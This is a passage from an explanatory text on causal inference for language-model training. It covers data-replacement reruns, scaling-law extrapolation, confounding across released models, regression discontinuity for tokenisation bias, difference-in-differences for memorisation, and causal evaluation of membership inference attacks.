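The researchers first select test questions on which the model's behaviour changes at a checkpoint, such as facts it starts to get right. They then search the data from just before that checkpoint for documents related to these questions, and edit or replace them. They go back to the previous checkpoint and repeat the training with the altered data, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the other documents.

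#### Facts

For simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents they found that mention both names with unrelated ones. This changed 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents in the repeated part of the training. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it was still 31 to 67 points higher than if the model had always given the most common answer to that type of question. When they replaced every document that mentioned *either* name, the model no longer learned the facts at all. However, this changed 17 to 44% of the documents and removed much of what the model could learn about France or Paris in general, so it is weaker evidence about how the model learns a particular fact.

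Conversely, moving documents that mention both names to an earlier point in training made the model learn some of the facts sooner.

Many exam questions have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers used search software to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. In one test, they selected SciQ science questions that the smaller model had just learned to answer. Replacing the documents found by a keyword search lowered accuracy on these questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. For questions from MMLU, the test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 76.0%. Replacing documents found by a search based on meaning had less effect.

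The 89.8% in both cases is below the original checkpoint's accuracy, which was 100% because the researchers had chosen questions it answered correctly. When they repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, accuracy was between 78 and 90%, depending on the model and the test. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the differences to the way the work was spread over many processors. Some of the correct answers in the original run were also lucky. A comparison with the original checkpoint would have counted this loss of 10 to 22 points as an effect of the missing documents. The researchers avoided this mistake by comparing several runs on altered data with several on unaltered data.

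Accuracy on the untargeted facts hardly changed, which is good evidence that the replacement did not damage the model in general. This check is less demanding than it seems, because a model may lose newly learned facts more easily than others after any disturbance. Replacing the same number of unrelated documents would test that possibility directly.

The treatment also removes documents that don't state the fact. When the language model GPT-5 judged samples of the documents that the different methods found, only 10 to 61% contained enough information to answer the question. Removing these documents does affect what the trained model learns, but part of the effect may come from removing related information.

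#### Gender bias

Nadkarni and colleagues used the same procedure to study gender stereotypes. WinoBias contains pairs of sentences that mention two professions and differ only in a pronoun, and the model has to say which profession the pronoun refers to. The researchers selected pairs that the model got right when the pronoun matched a stereotype and wrong when it did not. They then swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns, for example from "he" to "she", in the training documents that mentioned those professions, and repeated the training.

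This reduced the bias in both models, for mostly male and mostly female professions. It altered less than 1% of the words and word pieces in the data, so the treatment was much narrower than replacing whole documents. The main weakness is that the researchers selected few test cases, with only 29 pairs for the larger model's bias towards men and 18 for its bias towards women.

All of these experiments measure how a short stretch of early training affects the checkpoint at its end. A model that hasn't learned a fact by then could still learn it later from other documents, so the effect on the finished model may be much smaller. The results also don't show that the altered documents were the only cause, and Nadkarni and colleagues don't claim they were.

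The developer of the invented assistant could use the same procedure to find out why stating a profession matters. For example, the training data might contain conversations in which someone refuses to give an anonymous user a dose. The developer could replace these refusals with answers, repeat that part of the training several times, and measure all four refusal rates. Measuring only the overall refusal rate would not be enough, because it could fall without any change in the effect of stating a profession.

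### Smaller models and cheaper treatments

The most common substitute is a smaller model. A researcher can train dozens of small models with and without a change, so statistical and internal validity are easy to achieve. External validity is uncertain, because a large model might not respond in the same way.

Developers can sometimes predict a large model's performance from the results of small ones. König and colleagues describe how DeepSeek's developers did this for a model with 67 billion parameters, using models that used 1,000 times less computing power. Such predictions rely on *scaling laws*, which are formulas fitted to the results of small models. They work best for the error in predicting text, which usually falls smoothly as models grow, and are less reliable when the training setup changes. A law fitted to one mix of training data may fail for another, and a different learning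 rate can change which dataset looks best.

When Nadkarni and colleagues moved relevant documents to an earlier point in training, accuracy on the selected MMLU questions rose by 8 points in their smaller model and 40 in their larger one. The two experiments used different questions and different parts of the training, so they are not a clean comparison of model sizes. Still, the smaller model's result alone would have given no reason to expect a 40-point rise in the larger one.

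Behaviours that appear only in larger models are harder still. A very small model might fail to connect "I'm a nurse" with a question about a sedative. Stating a profession would then have no effect on its refusals, so the developer could not use it to study how training changes that effect. Training more small models cannot show where the prediction stops working, so the developer has to train at least one larger model to check.

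Another substitute keeps the large model but reduces the computation needed for the treatment. To find out what a set of documents does in pretraining, researchers often *fine-tune* a finished model on them, which means briefly training it further. König and colleagues warn that this may measure a different effect. In privacy studies, for instance, researchers often fine-tune a model on the same documents several times, then test how much it reveals about them. In pretraining, a model usually sees each document once and may forget it as training continues. Fine-tuning therefore tends to exaggerate how much private information a pretrained model would reveal.

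Similarly, a few hundred conversations in which the assistant answers clinicians directly might change its refusals a lot if it were trained on them last, but not at all if they were spread among billions of other documents. This is not a problem for a developer who plans to add the conversations by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is then the treatment of interest.

Researchers can also replace the outcome with one that is easier to measure, such as a model's score on a small part of a test. According to König and colleagues, methods that predict the full score from a few questions fail for the best models, which developers often care about most.

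### Comparing models that already exist

Researchers can compare the many models that companies have already trained with different recipes, treating each model as one case in an observational study. König and colleagues see confounding as the main threat to this approach, but the small number of well-documented models is also a problem. Few developers fully describe their training. Many keep even the size of a model secret, and those who release the weights often do not disclose the mix of data, which can have thousands of components. There are far more possible explanations than well-documented models, so researchers have to leave most features of the recipe out of the analysis.

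A model's training date is a particularly important confounder. Newer models need much less computing power than older ones to reach a given test score, possibly because of better architectures. But developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the tests. Both changes happened over the same years, so a comparison of old and new architectures also compares old and new data.

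Suppose five models trained on a certain safety dataset refuse 10 percentage points less often than five models trained without it. If all five models with the data are from 2026 and all the others are from 2023, the difference could come from anything else that changed in those three years. A researcher cannot adjust for the year, because no year has models of both kinds. OpenAI models' inflation estimates rise with each year of release, and that rise is hard to attribute to any one change for the same reason.

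Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose study König and colleagues describe, tried to remove the effect of test-like data by fine-tuning every model on the same test-related material. This makes the models more comparable, but it also changes the question from how well the original training worked to how well each model adapts to the test.

Developers can cause *selection bias* by choosing which results to publish. König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies privately run many versions of a model on a test and publish only the best score. If a company tries five equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will on average be about 2.3 points above their true score. This will make the company's training methods appear better than they are.

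Combining models from many companies gives a larger sample, but it averages over different training recipes, so opposite effects can cancel out. One model's training can also affect another model, which would violate the assumption of no interference. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues tested for gender bias were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, so a change to DeepSeek-R1's training could have changed them too.

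### Many cases in one training run

A single training run uses millions of documents, and some researchers treat each document as a separate case. They compare how the finished model handles documents that were in its training data with how it handles documents that were not. This gives large samples and needs no extra runs. Every case also shares the same training recipe, so differences between companies or years cannot confound the comparison.

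The documents still have to be comparable, and one document must not affect the outcome for another. The second condition is hard to meet because all the documents train the same model. Training on one document changes the model's weights, which affects its response to every other document. König and colleagues note that this kind of interference has received little attention.

#### A cutoff in the vocabulary

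*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) studies how the choice of tokens affects a model. Before the model processes text, software called a tokeniser divides it into tokens. The model receives "hello" as one token if the word is in the tokeniser's vocabulary, but may otherwise receive "he" and "llo". Ideally, the model would give the word the same probability either way.

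Comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because common words are more likely to be in it. But many tokenisers build their vocabulary by adding one item at a time, in order of a score such as frequency, and stop at an arbitrary number K, such as 32,000. Items just before and just after the cutoff should be very similar. A *regression discontinuity* design uses this similarity. It fits a smooth curve to the outcome on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between them:

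$$\psi = \lim_{k \to K^-} E[Y \mid \text{rank} = k] - \lim_{k \to K^+} E[Y \mid \text{rank} = k]$$

Here Y is the average log-probability the model gives to the item's characters. The main assumption is *continuity*, which means that the average outcome would change smoothly at the cutoff if the vocabulary made no difference.

In a small model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for items just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for items just outside. The difference of 2.88 means a probability about 18 times higher (Lesci and colleagues give 17). The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 items around the cutoff, but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was only about 1, or a probability 2.7 times higher. A researcher who extrapolated from the smallest model would have greatly overestimated the effect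 in the largest.

Interference could occur because items share parts. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model gets less practice with "he" and "llo" as separate tokens, and may become worse at predicting other words made from them. Those words are outside the vocabulary, so this would make the jump at the cutoff too large. The bias is probably small for a vocabulary of 32,000, because items near the cutoff are fairly rare and each has little influence on the rest. It could matter more for a vocabulary of 8,000, where items near the cutoff are more common.

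The result also applies only near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues suggest it may extend further because the fitted curves are almost flat, but very common words could still behave differently.

#### Before and after a document

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model memorises its training documents. They define memorisation as the effect that training on a document has on the model's ability to predict it. Because the model trains on one batch of documents at a time, they could observe its predictions before and after each batch.

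Their method is *difference-in-differences*. It takes the improvement on a batch since just before the model trained on it, and subtracts the improvement on documents that the model never trained on:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

Here *g* is the step at which the model trains on the batch, *c* is the later checkpoint at which the researchers test it, and ∞ marks the documents left out of training. Suppose the average log-probability of a batch rises from −100 to −90, while that of the left-out documents rises from −98 to −96. The estimate is 10 − 2 = 8. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 6, because the batch was harder to predict from the start.

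The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without training on the batch, the model's predictions would have improved equally for both groups. It also assumes *no anticipation*, meaning that a document has no effect before the model trains on it. One group can be harder to predict than the other, as long as the difference would have stayed the same without that training.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models. Larger models memorised more and forgot more slowly. Memorisation also depended on the learning rate and on when a document appeared in training. The pattern was similar across sizes, so researchers could use small models to predict memorisation in larger ones.

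Interference that affects both groups equally does not bias the estimate, because the subtraction removes it. But if a batch contains several copies of the same news story, each copy makes the others easier to predict, and the method would count this as memorisation of each individual document. The estimate can instead be too low if the developer removes duplicates from the training data but not from the comparison documents. The comparison documents may then have more near-copies in the training data than the batch does, so interference improves the model's predictions of them more.

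The estimates describe one trained model, which is useful for checking whether that model has memorised private text. They do not show whether another run of the same recipe would memorise as much. Because they are averages over a batch, they also cannot show whether the model memorised a specific document.

#### Was this document in the training data?

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to tell from a model's output whether a given document was in its training data. Researchers use the success of such attacks to measure how much a model reveals about that data. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats this measurement as a causal question, with a document's inclusion in the training data as the treatment and the attack's score for that document as the outcome.

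Researchers can test an attack in three ways. If they train a new model for each document and decide at random whether to include it, they have an ordinary randomised experiment. If they train one model and randomly choose which of many documents to include, there is no confounding, but the documents can interfere with one another. If they have only a finished model, they must also find documents that were not in its training data, such as articles published later. These may differ from the training documents in subject and style, which adds confounding to the interference.

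Even and colleagues show that randomising many documents in one run can still give accurate results if the training is *stable*, meaning that replacing one document changes the model very little. For *n* documents and scores between 0 and 1, the error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \alpha\sqrt{n} + \beta\sqrt{n}$$

Here α limits how much replacing one training document can change the average score on new documents, and β limits how much it can change the score of any other training document. The first term comes from ordinary chance and shrinks as *n* grows, while the other two come from interference and grow with *n*. With 10,000 documents, the first term is 0.01. If β is one in a million, the β term is 0.0001. If β is 0.01, the β term is 1, as large as the whole range of scores, so the formula gives no guarantee.

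β is close to zero for models that fit their training data almost perfectly. This is not much help for the pretraining of language models, which usually see each document only once and still predict it imperfectly. In such cases, researchers need some other reason to believe that β is small. In a simulation with simple linear models, which do meet the conditions, one run gave nearly the same results as many.

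For finished models, Even and colleagues correct for the confounding by weighting documents by how likely they were to be in the training data. They measure an attack's success by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is 0.5 for random guessing.

In one test, they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, and used titles from the second Trump administration as the outside documents. The attack's AUC was over 0.95. After the correction it was about 0.6, close to the result with Biden titles held out of training. Most of the attack's apparent success had therefore come from differences between the two administrations' language. For an image classifier, the correction lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 when both groups of images came from the same source. For a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the correction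 removed most of the signal for scientific papers and code, so the attack provided little evidence that the model had memorised them.

The weights correct for differences between the documents, but not for interference. To trust the corrected results, researchers still have to assume that the training was stable.

### When interference is the effect of interest

Developers can also add artificial documents to the training data, choosing at random which ones to include. Randomisation removes confounding, but König and colleagues point out that adding many such documents changes the training recipe. In one method, the added documents lowered accuracy by up to 5%. The model that developers study then differs somewhat from the one users will receive.

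Single-run designs work best for outcomes that belong to one document or one word, such as whether the model has memorised it. But when studying refusal rates, the developer of the invented assistant wants to know whether training on a particular conversation with a nurse changes how the model answers *other* people, and single-run designs have to assume that this influence is negligible. To measure it, the developer needs several models trained with the conversations and several trained without them, even if the models are small or the runs repeat only part of the training.
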